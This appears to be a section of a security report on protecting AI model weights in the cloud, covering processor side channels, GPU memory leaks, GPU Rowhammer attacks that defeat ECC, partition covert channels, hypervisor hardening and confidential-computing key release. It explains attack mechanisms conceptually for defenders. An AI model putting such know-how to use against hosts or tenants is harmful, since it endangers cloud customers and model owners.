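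The Rain attack worked on a commercial cloud's production servers, under heavy load and without inside knowledge, and recovered a complete key in most runs. Developing it took expertise, but later teams need less because Hertogh and colleagues published their code, which AWS and Google both used to reproduce the attack. Someone adapting it to another provider would still have to work out that provider's kernel by hand.

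The tests did not cover how an attacker gets onto the victim's server. The researchers put both guests on the same machine, whereas a thief would have to rent guests repeatedly until one landed on the same server as the model they wanted. That may be feasible if the service runs on thousands of shared servers. If a model fills a whole server, no other tenant can share its processor, so the attack fails.

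#### Do newer processors solve the problem?

L1TF affects Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation. Intel fixed the flaw in hardware in later processors, but cloud providers keep their servers for many years. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google Cloud's 20 may run on affected processors. The providers do not publish how many machines of each type they operate, so these figures do not show what share of their servers may be affected.

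AI services are fairly well protected against L1TF itself because these processors are ageing. Providers usually buy recent GPUs in new servers, so a large model is unlikely to run on a server with a Skylake processor. Small models on older machines and the other systems a developer relies on are more exposed. A build server or administration tool on an old machine may hold credentials for the same storage that the newest GPU server uses.

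Replacing old processors removes known flaws, but researchers keep finding others. Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023), an open-source cloud project, lists four from a single summer: Zenbleed on AMD's Zen 2, Inception on Zen 1 to 4, div0 on Zen 1, and Downfall on several generations of Intel processors. Hertogh and colleagues add one on AMD processors from 2025. VMScape then turned out to affect Zen 5, AMD's latest generation at the time of publication.

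These flaws differ in what they leak and how quickly, so each new one needs its own calculation. VMScape scores 6.5 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, while the worst flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit score 9.0. That gap seems reasonable if the concern is theft of a model's weights, because a container escape can expose all of them at once. But VMScape's lower score understates the danger to an owner whose guest holds a long-lived storage key, because a thief may need only a few dozen leaked bytes.

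## Can one customer read what another keeps or leaves in GPU memory?

Attacks that exploit processor flaws mostly don't expose the weights of a model in service, because those weights are in GPU memory. Another customer might reach that memory through the GPU, either while both customers are using it or after the model's owner has released it. In 2026, researchers read all of a workstation GPU's memory this way. On data-centre GPUs, attacks from 2025 and 2026 revealed what kind of program was running, and in one case how long its prompts were, but not a model's weights.

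### How customers share a GPU

A provider can reserve a GPU for one customer, rent it to several customers one after another, let them take turns in short time slices, or divide it into hardware partitions.

With time slices, customers take turns computing on the GPU, but each customer's data can stay in its memory throughout. Page tables keep the data separate, much as on an ordinary processor. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's driver writes these page tables, which are also stored in GPU memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs programs from several containers at the same time and also separates them with page tables.

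NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, MIG, also gives each instance its own cache banks and memory controllers, as *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) explains.

Memory also keeps its contents until something overwrites them, so someone has to clear it before it passes to another customer.

| Arrangement | What separates customers | Who has to clear the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for one customer | Nobody else uses the GPU | Nobody, until the customer gives it up |
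| One customer after another | Only time | The provider, between rentals |
| Time slices | Page tables | The driver, whenever it reassigns memory |
| MIG instances | Page tables and separate memory hardware | The driver or provider, before reassigning an instance |

When a provider passes a whole GPU through to a guest, the provider must clear the GPU's memory itself before the next customer uses it. The departing customer may forget to, and the next one has root in the guest and could install a driver that skips the clearing. Customers have no easy way to check that the provider has cleared the memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) wrote in *LeftoverLocals* that they knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data and no portable test for leaks. A model's owner can overwrite the weights before giving up a GPU, but not if the guest has crashed.

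There is some evidence that GPU memory is cleared between programs that share one NVIDIA driver. *GPUBreach* reports filling a GPU's memory with data, letting another program run, and then finding about 100 pages that now held zeros.

### LeftoverLocals

Besides its main memory, a GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB for each group of arithmetic units. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that some GPUs didn't clear this area between programs (CVE-2023-4969). An attacker without special privileges could read the leftover data using a GPU program of fewer than ten lines.

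The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers. One program filled local memory with a known value, and another looked for that value there. They found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers saw no leak on the two Intel GPUs they tested. NVIDIA may have learned from earlier studies, which had found similar leaks on its GPUs.

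All the tested devices were phones, tablets, personal computers or consumer graphics cards. Data also leaked between containers on shared Linux machines. Sorensen and Khlaaf had no conclusive evidence about cloud servers, but they thought large providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a vulnerable way.

#### Why the attack recovered answers and not the model

The main experiment ran an open model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has about 5 MB of local memory. From each of the model's 33 layers, the attacker could capture about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of the layer's input, for a total of about 80 MB of weights per pass through the model. At five bits per weight, the whole model takes up about 4.4 GB, so this was less than 2 percent of it. More passes would probably add little, because the software works through each layer in the same order and leaves much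 the same fragments behind.

However, 80 MB is enough to recognise a public model, which the attacker can then download. After that, the attacker needed only the input to the last layer, which takes up 4 KB and fits entirely in local memory. Multiplying it by the downloaded weights gave the next piece of the model's answer. The recovered text had some missing, repeated and substituted words but was easy to follow. The researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's routines with a more conventional one to simplify the demonstration, so attacking the unmodified program could take more work.

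A secret model has no public copy to supply the other 98 percent of the weights. The attack therefore mainly threatened people who used open models on shared machines.

#### What the makers fixed

By February 2024, Apple had fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in January. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. AMD's devices were still affected while the company considered what to do.

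One open-source driver for AMD GPUs wiped local memory, but as a separate task after a program had finished. An attacker's program could run before the wipe. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish the wipe before it can start anyone else's program.

### From corrupting a model to reading it

A GPU's main memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row repeatedly and very rapidly, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

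*GPUHammer* (2025) produced the first such flips on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that the earlier team tested a single card and found only eight flips in four sections of its memory. Those flips were enough to damage a neighbour's model weights and make the model much less accurate. But changing a weight doesn't tell the attacker its original value, so this attack could sabotage a model but not steal it.

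In 2026, three teams gained access to GPU memory by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables. The *GPUBreach* attacker first finds a place in memory where a bit flips reliably, then fills and frees memory at the right moments so that the driver puts one of the attacker's page tables there. The flip changes the address in one entry of that table to an address where the attacker has arranged for another of their page tables to be. The attacker's program can then edit that second table, and so read or change any page on the GPU.

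The team used this access to copy the weights of models with about 7 billion parameters while the attacker and victim took turns using one GPU. They also recovered private keys in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although a key was typically in GPU memory for only 0.6 milliseconds.

#### Taking over the machine

All three attacks can go on to take control of the machine that runs the GPU's driver. GDDRHammer and GeForge, the third attack, can do this only if the IOMMU, which limits what a device can reach in main memory, is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes off as the default setting. *GPUBreach* works with the IOMMU on, because the driver must share some memory with the GPU and trusts the messages there. A malformed message makes the driver overwrite kernel memory, which gives the attacker root access.

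How much this endangers other customers depends on where the driver runs. If several customers' containers share one driver, the attacker gets root on the machine that runs them all. If the provider has passed the GPU through to one customer's guest, the driver runs in that guest, where the customer usually already has root.

*GPUBreach* also fails when guests take turns on NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, because NVIDIA disables unified memory in that arrangement. The attack depends on this feature, which automatically moves pages between main memory and the GPU. Google presumably saw little danger to its own customers, since it paid the team $600, compared with over $150,000 for L1TF Reloaded.

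### Attacks that get past error correction

The 2025 attack and the three early 2026 attacks worked with error correction (ECC) switched off. Many operators leave it off on these cards because it uses about 6 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, which was enough protection for a time.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes far more bit flips than earlier ones. Memory chips have checks to detect rows that a program is hammering, so attackers also access decoy rows. Earlier attacks hammered the decoys as hard as the rows that cause the flips. The new attack hammers the rows that cause the flips much harder and times its accesses to avoid the chips' checks. The table uses the paper's comparison for the RTX A6000.

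| Attack | Bit flips per GB, ECC off | What it achieves | Settings it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Corrupts a model | ECC off |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Reads GPU memory, takes over the machine | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Reads GPU memory, takes over the machine | ECC off |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Reads GPU memory, takes over the machine | ECC and IOMMU off |
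| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Reads GPU memory, takes over the machine | Works with ECC on |

On the A6000, ECC appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. This lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit that was correct and reports no problem.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. The missed error was enough to become root on the machine, even with the IOMMU on. A detected error shuts down every program on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use a damaged page table. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this second attack, which can gain root only if the IOMMU is off.

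The team had the GPU to itself in these tests. Preparation took four days and relied on a predictable memory layout, which an attacker is less likely to have on a busy shared GPU. Crashing a neighbour's model is easier, since the team caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. An administrator might notice those crashes or a sudden rise in corrected errors.

#### Which GPUs are vulnerable

The new attack worked on four workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Lin and colleagues rented three of the four from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn on ECC. Consumer cards can be vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, and flips on most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested.

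Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on three data-centre cards with GDDR6 memory, the A10, L4 and L40. They also found none on the A30, which uses HBM2. The GPUs that run the largest models use stacked memory of the same family. These results are encouraging, but the team tried its attack on only 1 GB of each card's memory, and different access patterns might succeed. In its security notice, NVIDIA says that several generations of GPUs may be affected, including the data-centre generation Hopper.

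NVIDIA published guidance on the new attack on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a research computing network, told its sites that the attack has no CVE number, so scanners that look for known CVEs won't flag vulnerable cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives 15 November as the release date for the exploit code.

### Leakage between partitions and between GPUs

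MIG divides a GPU's memory hardware between instances, but the instances still share some other parts. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two of these shared parts on NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre product that combines an Arm processor with a Hopper GPU.

The GPU in a GH200 can use the CPU's main memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each page, and the driver moves a page into GPU memory when its count reaches 256. All MIG instances share one pool of counters. A spy can access a page of their own 254 times, wait, then access it twice more. If the page doesn't move, a neighbour's activity has probably pushed the spy's counter out of the pool. The spy can also measure how long the shared driver takes to move a page, because neighbours' requests slow it down.

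With these timings, the researchers could tell language models apart with roughly 90 percent accuracy and estimate the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average. The attacker never reads the neighbour's memory, so the method can't recover weights. Recognising a model presumably requires earlier measurements of that model or one like it, which an attacker wouldn't have for a secret design.

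Two cooperating programs can also send data across the partition by deliberately disturbing the counters, at about 8,500 bits per second in the tests. A malicious package running beside the model server in the owner's instance could pass a 32-byte key to a program across the partition in about a thirtieth of a second. It wouldn't need the network, where the owner might have set limits and alerts. At the same rate, 140 GB of weights would take over four years.

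NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It called the leakage coarse and said that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA's claim about NVLink is also hard to reconcile with *NVBleed* (2025), which reports that NVLink activity leaked between virtual machines on Google Cloud. A spy could gather information about what the 3D program Blender was doing on another GPU. A customer with a whole GPU may therefore still reveal some activity to neighbours if the server links its GPUs.

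The software around a GH200's partitions is a bigger risk to a model's weights than these timings. NVIDIA doesn't support virtual GPUs on Arm systems, so customers with separate MIG instances run their workloads in containers that share one kernel and one driver. A container escape, such as those through NVIDIA's container toolkit, could give an intruder control of that driver and therefore access to every instance's memory.

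## What does well-built virtualisation prevent?

Hertogh and colleagues used L1TF Reloaded, their attack on older Intel processors, to recover a web server's private key from a neighbouring guest on Google Cloud. On AWS, the same attack revealed only the host's own records. Both companies' servers had vulnerable processors, the same basic defences against L1TF and a hypervisor derived from KVM. The results differed because AWS's hypervisor had no access to guests' memory through its own page tables.

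Several other design choices make it harder for a tenant or the provider's staff to read a model in memory. The best documented design is AWS's Nitro System. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review by the British security consultancy NCC Group, describes its three main parts. Nitro cards, which are separate from the main circuit board, control the server and handle its disks and networks. A security chip protects the firmware against unauthorised changes. A deliberately minimal hypervisor keeps the guest virtual machines apart.

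### Less host software within a guest's reach

KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so its code runs with the same privileges as the kernel's scheduler, memory management and network code, as the Russian trade site CNews points out in *Где остановится атака* (2026) ("Where the attack will stop"). A guest may therefore take over its host through code unrelated to virtualisation, as with PwnEscape, a flaw in the network code. CNews argues that the number of flaws in a hypervisor is a poor measure of its safety, and that buyers should ask which privileges a faulty component has and what an attacker gains by exploiting it.

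AWS moved much of this code off the server's main processors. When a guest sends a packet or writes to a disk, a Nitro card handles the request. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that, as a result, customers' data don't pass through the host's memory or processor caches on the way to a disk or network. The hypervisor mainly allocates memory and processor cores.

The cards take over device emulation and networking, the two kinds of host code that handle the most input from guests. They don't replace the code that manages page tables and interrupts, where researchers found the other three KVM flaws of 2026. A minimal hypervisor can also inherit flaws from the larger program it was based on. Hertogh and colleagues found the code their attack needed in the public version of KVM, and confirmed that AWS's hypervisor contained it too.

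The cards have to process requests from hostile guests, so they become targets. A flaw in their software could be serious, because the cards also send the hypervisor instructions for dividing the server.

Google has instead cut KVM down. Google Cloud says it removed unused components, such as a driver for old computer mice, and limited the instructions that the hypervisor imitates. It also replaced QEMU with its own program for imitating devices, so an attack written for QEMU's code, such as VMScape, would at least need reworking. Google Cloud adds that its staff had found nine flaws in KVM, while outsiders had found none that affected its cloud, but L1TF Reloaded has since affected Google's customers.

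#### Why didn't PwnEscape affect AWS's services?

According to AWS's bulletin, the flaw did not affect EC2, Lambda or Fargate, but the passages quoted in iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* give no reason. The Nitro cards are a natural explanation for EC2, though AWS hasn't confirmed it.

The cards explain less about why Lambda and Fargate are protected. Both services use Firecracker, and so did Vercel when researchers leaked host memory from its servers. AWS must therefore run Firecracker differently in some way that matters, but it hasn't said how. Other companies that use Firecracker can't assume they have the same protection.

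### A confined process around each guest

Firecracker emulates only the few devices that a small virtual machine needs, so a guest has less code to attack than under QEMU. AWS says that a Firecracker guest can start a customer's program in 125 milliseconds and needs as little as 5 MB of extra memory. This overhead is low enough for a provider to give each customer a separate guest instead of a container, although each guest that runs a model still needs a GPU or a share of one.

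In normal use, a companion program called the jailer confines each guest's Firecracker process before any customer's code runs. It removes the process's root privileges, gives it a separate view of the system, restricts it to one directory and blocks most of its calls to the kernel.

Firecracker's jailer is more useful against bugs in Firecracker, such as the one AWS (2026) announced in April, than against flaws in the host kernel, because the kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions.

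*CVE-2026-1386* (2026), an AWS bulletin from January, describes a flaw in the jailer itself that could in some circumstances let a user overwrite any file on the host. This time AWS explains that its services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder, and the attack depended on such access. It advises other operators who can't update to restrict access to the folder too. Whether a company running an affected version of Firecracker was vulnerable could therefore have depended on one folder's permissions.

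### Processor cores for one customer at a time

Many processor attacks need the attacker and the victim to share a core. Some of them leak data from the core's first-level cache. In *Address Space Isolation*, a post on Oracle's blog, Chartre and Wilk point out that later attacks recovered data from other small components that a core's two threads share. Giving each core to one customer removes all these sources of leaks between customers.

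AWS gives most of its virtual machines their own cores and memory for as long as they run on a host. A c5.4xlarge guest, for example, has eight cores with two threads each and 32 GB of memory. AWS's hypervisor also never merges identical memory pages from different guests, which some hypervisors do to save space.

There are two exceptions. AWS's cheaper "burstable" guests, intended for light use, may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the last guest left behind. Smaller guests may also share the processor's largest cache. An owner is unlikely to run a large model on a burstable guest, but could easily use one for an administration tool that holds the key to the checkpoint's storage service.

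Separate cores don't isolate a guest from the hypervisor, which runs on the guest's own cores whenever the guest needs it. L1TF Reloaded exploited this gap. The table combines comparisons from Chartre and Weisse (2020), the conference talk *Address Space Isolation*, and Hertogh and colleagues' paper.

| Defence against L1TF | Whose data a hostile guest could still read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | The host's and other guests' | None |
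| One customer per core, and an empty cache whenever a guest starts running | The host's, including any guest memory that the host can load | The lowest of the measures that stop direct attacks between guests |
| The same, with the second thread paused while the hypervisor runs | Only its own | Large slowdown |
| One thread per core, and an empty cache whenever a guest starts running | Only its own | Much less speed and capacity |
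| Hypervisor on separate cores (Quarantine, a research design) | Only its own | Not reported for hosts with several guests |
| Guests' memory unmapped from the hypervisor | The host data that remain mapped | Low |

AWS and Google both used the defence in the second row. AWS also used the one in the last row.

### How memory unmapping works

L1TF Reloaded relies on the direct map, the range of kernel addresses through which Linux normally reaches all physical memory, including every guest's. The attacker chooses an out-of-range list index that leads the processor to the direct-map address of another guest's page. The processor then looks up this address in the hypervisor's page tables and loads the data into the cache.

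Memory unmapping makes that lookup fail. The provider removes guests' pages from the direct map, so the processor finds no entry and has no physical location to load from. None of the other guest's data then enter the cache. Chartre and Weisse say that a processor can't speculate through a page fault, the error that a missing entry causes.

Guests keep working normally because the processor finds their memory through the second set of page tables, which unmapping doesn't change. The hypervisor occasionally needs a guest's data, for instance to emulate a device, and must then briefly map the page. AWS's hypervisor presumably does this less often than others because the Nitro cards handle disks and networks.

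Linux has several tools for unmapping memory, but the operator has to choose what to unmap, which Hertogh and colleagues consider the main difficulty. Guests' data can also end up in the kernel's stacks, which hold the working values of unfinished tasks, and in buffers for disk and network traffic. Some of these buffers are hard to unmap because the whole kernel uses them.

#### What still leaked on AWS

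On AWS the researchers could still read the host kernel's own data, but guests' memory was missing from the direct map. They also found that the hypervisor did not keep guests' register contents in the usual place. Registers, the processor's smallest and fastest storage, can briefly hold parts of an encryption key.

Hertogh and colleagues did not check the kernel's stacks or the traffic buffers, and AWS did not tell them exactly what it unmaps. Their result is therefore good evidence that most of a guest's memory was out of reach, but it doesn't rule out small leaks. AWS claims in its paper that Nitro's design gave it "natural immunity" to L1TF. That claim is too strong, since the researchers used L1TF to read host data on AWS's production servers.

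#### When unmapping doesn't help

Unmapping a guest's memory stops an attacker from tricking the hypervisor into loading it. It doesn't stop an attacker who can run code in the host kernel, because that code can map the pages again. It also fails if a guest gains control of the second set of page tables, which refer directly to physical memory.

A flaw of this second kind became public in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's blog post *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, it affects AMD hosts that let guests run their own hypervisors. KVM could keep using a page table after freeing its memory. A guest with root could then supply false entries and map the host's physical memory into its own.

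Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the flaw and reported it to the cloud provider DigitalOcean. In a test on a DigitalOcean host, the researchers read about 127 GB of memory. That is nine tenths the size of Llama 3 70B's weights at 16 bits per parameter, and more than three times their size at four bits. TecAdmin doesn't say how long the reading took or whether other customers were using the host, and it reports no known attacks outside research. Still, the test is the clearest demonstration on a commercial cloud that a tenant could read as much host memory as a large model occupies. A model on a passed-through GPU would be exposed mainly through any copy of its weights left in main memory.

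### Google's address space isolation

Google responded to L1TF Reloaded with address space isolation (ASI), a more flexible form of unmapping. It gives KVM two sets of page tables for its own work. The full set covers everything, and the restricted set leaves out sensitive data such as guests' memory. A request from a guest then goes as follows:

1. KVM starts work with the restricted tables.
2. If the processor speculatively tries to load another guest's data, it finds no entry and loads nothing. It then discards the mistaken instruction, and KVM carries on.
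3. If KVM really needs sensitive data, the missing entry causes a page fault. The kernel switches to the full tables and KVM continues.
4. Before the guest runs again, the kernel can clear the cache and other places where traces of sensitive data might remain.

Clearing the cache at every switch between guest and hypervisor is slow. With ASI, the kernel needs to clear it only when secrets are "in flight", in the words of the slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Address Space Isolation*. The time saved depends on how often KVM needs the full page tables. While KVM is using them, the core's second thread could read whatever data KVM loads, unless the kernel pauses that thread.

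ASI has the same two limits as AWS's method. Someone has to decide which data count as sensitive, and an attacker who already runs code in the kernel can switch to the full tables.

Developers knew of this defence long before Google needed it. Chartre and Weisse presented it in August 2020. In July 2024, Google's Brendan Jackman proposed 26 patches to add it to Linux, in *Address Space Isolation (ASI) 2024*. Google put it on its servers with L1TF-vulnerable processors only after Hertogh and colleagues had reported their attack in May 2025. AWS's customers were better protected in the meantime because AWS had unmapped guests' memory before anyone showed that this was necessary.

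### Hosts that nobody can log in to

All these measures guard against tenants, not against an administrator with root on the host, so AWS removed that role. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro hosts have no login and no equivalent of a root user. Liguori is an AWS vice-president and the post promotes the product, but Redford and Kuan describe in some detail how the arrangement is supposed to work.

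AWS staff do maintenance by sending the host requests from a fixed list. Each request must include a token that shows who sent it and which servers they may act on. Tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many servers a person can affect in a given period. The host checks the sender's rights again before it acts. AWS logs every request, monitors the logs for unusual activity, and tests the monitoring with simulated attacks.

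No request on the list lets staff run commands of their own choice, install a special version of the software on one server, or move a customer's data to another machine. These limits would rule out the memory dumps and migrations that give administrators on other systems a copy of a model. Staff also have no emergency procedure for bypassing the restrictions.

The drawback is that staff can't inspect a faulty server while it is running. AWS says that in rare cases it has to work with the customer to reproduce a fault on separate test hardware.

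AWS's statement about access mentions guests' memory and encrypted storage but not GPU memory, which holds most of a running model. However, AWS says that none of the permitted requests gives staff access to customer data on the server, and that wording is broad enough to include the GPU.

#### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group to review these claims, and NCC Group published its report in spring 2023. Three of the seven claims it examined bear directly on a model in memory: that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative request can access customers' content there, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service. The other four concern stored data, network traffic, and the authorisation and logging of requests.

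NCC Group concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven claims. It judged that a malicious insider could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

The review was narrower than AWS's phrase "independent affirmation" suggests. NCC Group interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read design documents on an AWS computer without taking copies. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine how AWS had implemented particular components. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and physical security. NCC Group says it cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it, or confirm that the real system matches the design.

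So the review is useful evidence that AWS has a coherent design for keeping its staff out, but it provides little evidence about software mistakes, which the tenant attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited. The tests by Hertogh and colleagues are better evidence about the hypervisor because the researchers attacked production servers without inside knowledge.

The seven claims also cover only what AWS employees can do, not what AWS could do as a company. AWS writes and signs the software on its hosts, so it could in principle issue a version that reads guests' memory. NCC Group says its findings give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or under compulsion. Nitro's design therefore gives a model owner strong protection against a dishonest technician, but much less against AWS itself or a government with power over it.

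### Correcting hosts quickly

Even a careful design needs corrections, and large providers have two advantages in making them.

Some cloud providers get early warning of vulnerabilities. AWS was one of a small group of companies that worked on Spectre and Meltdown before they became public, and it says it had protected its infrastructure by the time they were announced. AWS and Google learned of L1TF Reloaded in May 2025, three months before the public did. Hertogh and colleagues told other cloud providers later.

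The other is the ability to change host software without stopping guests. AWS says Nitro's live-update technology lets it respond to new threats without disrupting customers' workloads. This is particularly valuable for models on passed-through GPUs, because a provider can't move those models to another host before a restart.

Smaller companies often have to wait for their Linux distribution to release a fix. New kernel versions released on 17 November 2026 fixed the KVM flaw that exposed DigitalOcean's host. Eight days later, TecAdmin reported that Debian 13 had the fix, but Debian 12 and four Ubuntu releases were still vulnerable. Operators can sometimes protect their servers in the meantime, as Hetzner did with its temporary filter against PwnEscape. They could block the KVM flaw by turning off nested virtualisation. These workarounds help only if the company hears of the flaw and acts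 the same day.

### How much do providers differ?

The evidence for AWS and Google includes an attack that outsiders ran on both companies' production servers. For Microsoft, AWS's paper cites HyperClear, a set of changes to the Hyper-V hypervisor, as an example of the extensive work some hypervisors needed to add address space isolation against L1TF. This passing remark by a competitor indicates that Hyper-V has the protection, but it is thin evidence. Hertogh and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on other hypervisors, but they tested only those derived from KVM, so their results don't show how strong Microsoft's version is.

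Smaller clouds probably vary most. Few can design their own cards or maintain a private version of KVM, so many presumably run a standard Linux kernel with its full network code and default settings. DigitalOcean's case shows what one flaw in that code can expose. To its credit, DigitalOcean rewarded researchers for reporting such flaws. A provider without such a programme may have the same weaknesses but no published incidents.

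Strong virtualisation also does not protect customers from each other when a hosting service separates them only with containers, as some of the AI services that Wiz investigated did.

### What a dedicated host adds

A tenant who doesn't trust the barriers between customers can pay for a physical server that runs only one customer's guests at a time. AWS offers this as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. This protects against both known and unknown flaws, because a VM escape would lead to a host with no other customer's guests on it, and an attacker would have no other customer to target through a shared processor.

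At AWS and Google, dedicated hosts run the same software as shared ones, so an operator who could read a guest's memory on a shared host can also read it on a dedicated one. The provider still has to clear the server's memory between customers.

A dedicated host adds little for a model that uses all eight GPUs in a server, because such a model rarely shares the server with other customers. It helps more for a model on one or two GPUs. It may help most for the small machines around the model, which hold storage keys, build disk images or manage logins. These need few resources, so they usually share a server with other customers' machines.

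### What a tenant can check

Tenants can observe some of these protections from inside a guest. AWS shows guests the processor's true layout, so a customer can work out whether a guest shares its largest cache with other guests. Hertogh and colleagues used timing measurements to identify the processor and infer which L1TF defences were active, though few customers could repeat that work and fewer would get permission to do so.

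Most of the protections are invisible from inside a guest. A tenant can't see whether the hypervisor has unmapped the guest's memory, whether the jailer surrounds a Firecracker process, which kernel the host runs, or whether an employee can log in. To establish that AWS unmaps guests' memory, the researchers had to attack AWS with permission and then ask the company. An ordinary customer has to rely on the provider's documents, reviews such as NCC Group's, and the contract. If the provider later changes the host's software, the tenant may not see any difference from inside the guest.

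## What does encrypting memory in use add?

Confidential computing treats the host and hypervisor as hostile, so a tenant has to trust the provider less. The hardware prevents the host and hypervisor from reading the guest's memory in plaintext, and the model's owner releases the decryption key for the weights only after checking signed evidence about the server. An administrator with root on the host, or a tenant who has escaped onto it, then sees only ciphertext or is denied access.

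The main processor can encrypt memory in use by running the guest as a confidential virtual machine, which Intel offers as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that it never gives to the hypervisor, although the hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how AMD extended its version in steps. The first release encrypted memory, and the second also encrypted the guest's registers. A hostile hypervisor could still remap pages or put back old data, so SEV-SNP added a hardware table that records which guest owns each physical page.

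The signed evidence is called attestation. The chip measures the software that the guest starts with, adds its own firmware version and settings, and signs the resulting report with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The guest's owner can check this report from anywhere.

### Encryption that the hypervisor can see through

A provider can truthfully advertise encrypted memory that its hypervisor can still read. AWS states that memory is always encrypted on its servers with Graviton2, AMD Milan or Intel Ice Lake processors and their successors, but that only guests with SEV-SNP turned on have their own key. With ordinary memory encryption, the hardware decrypts data for any software allowed to read the address, including the hypervisor. AWS's *Confidential computing* describes memory encryption as an additional defence against physical attacks.

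| Who tries to read the weights | No memory encryption | Encryption against physical theft | Confidential guest and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen memory module | Any plaintext that remains | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Administrator with root on the host | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext or no access |
| Tenant who has escaped onto the host | Plaintext | Plaintext | Ciphertext or no access |
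| Anyone with root in the owner's guest | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |

### One model load, step by step

Suppose an owner wants to run Llama 3 70B, which has 140 GB of weights, on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic and from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

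1. The owner encrypts the weights, builds and signs a guest image that contains the model server, and stores the decryption key in a key service. A policy there lists the software, firmware and hardware that may receive the key.
2. The provider starts the guest from that image and passes the GPU through to it. The GPU starts in confidential mode and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU driver in the guest and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, so the host can no longer read what passes between them.
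4. A verifier sends the guest a fresh random number. The guest returns signed evidence from the processor and the GPU that includes this number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the values the owner expects. It rejects unknown firmware, a changed guest image or a disabled security feature.
6. The key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this guest can open it, and sends it.
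7. The guest decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The driver encrypts them again under the session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it.

The second round of encryption slows loading. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 3.5 GB per second from processor to GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. At those rates, the 140 GB would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. Another of their tests reached about 10 GB per second. Even a 40-second load matters little for a server that then runs for weeks.

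Once the weights are on the GPU, the host can't map the GPU's memory or read it through the management controller, and the GPU turns off its hardware debugging port. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), so they protect it only by blocking access. The same study reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt it.

### Who can release the key

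The arrangement depends on the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key service. But an intruder who took over the owner's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to give themselves access, and decrypt the weights. The provider could also bypass the policy, so this option doesn't protect an owner who distrusts the provider.

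An owner can run the service on its own machine instead, but it must then write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake in that code could let a false report through. The third option is to run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. RAND, an American research organisation, effectively requires this third option for the two highest of its five security levels. It recommends those two levels for models whose theft would be dangerous.

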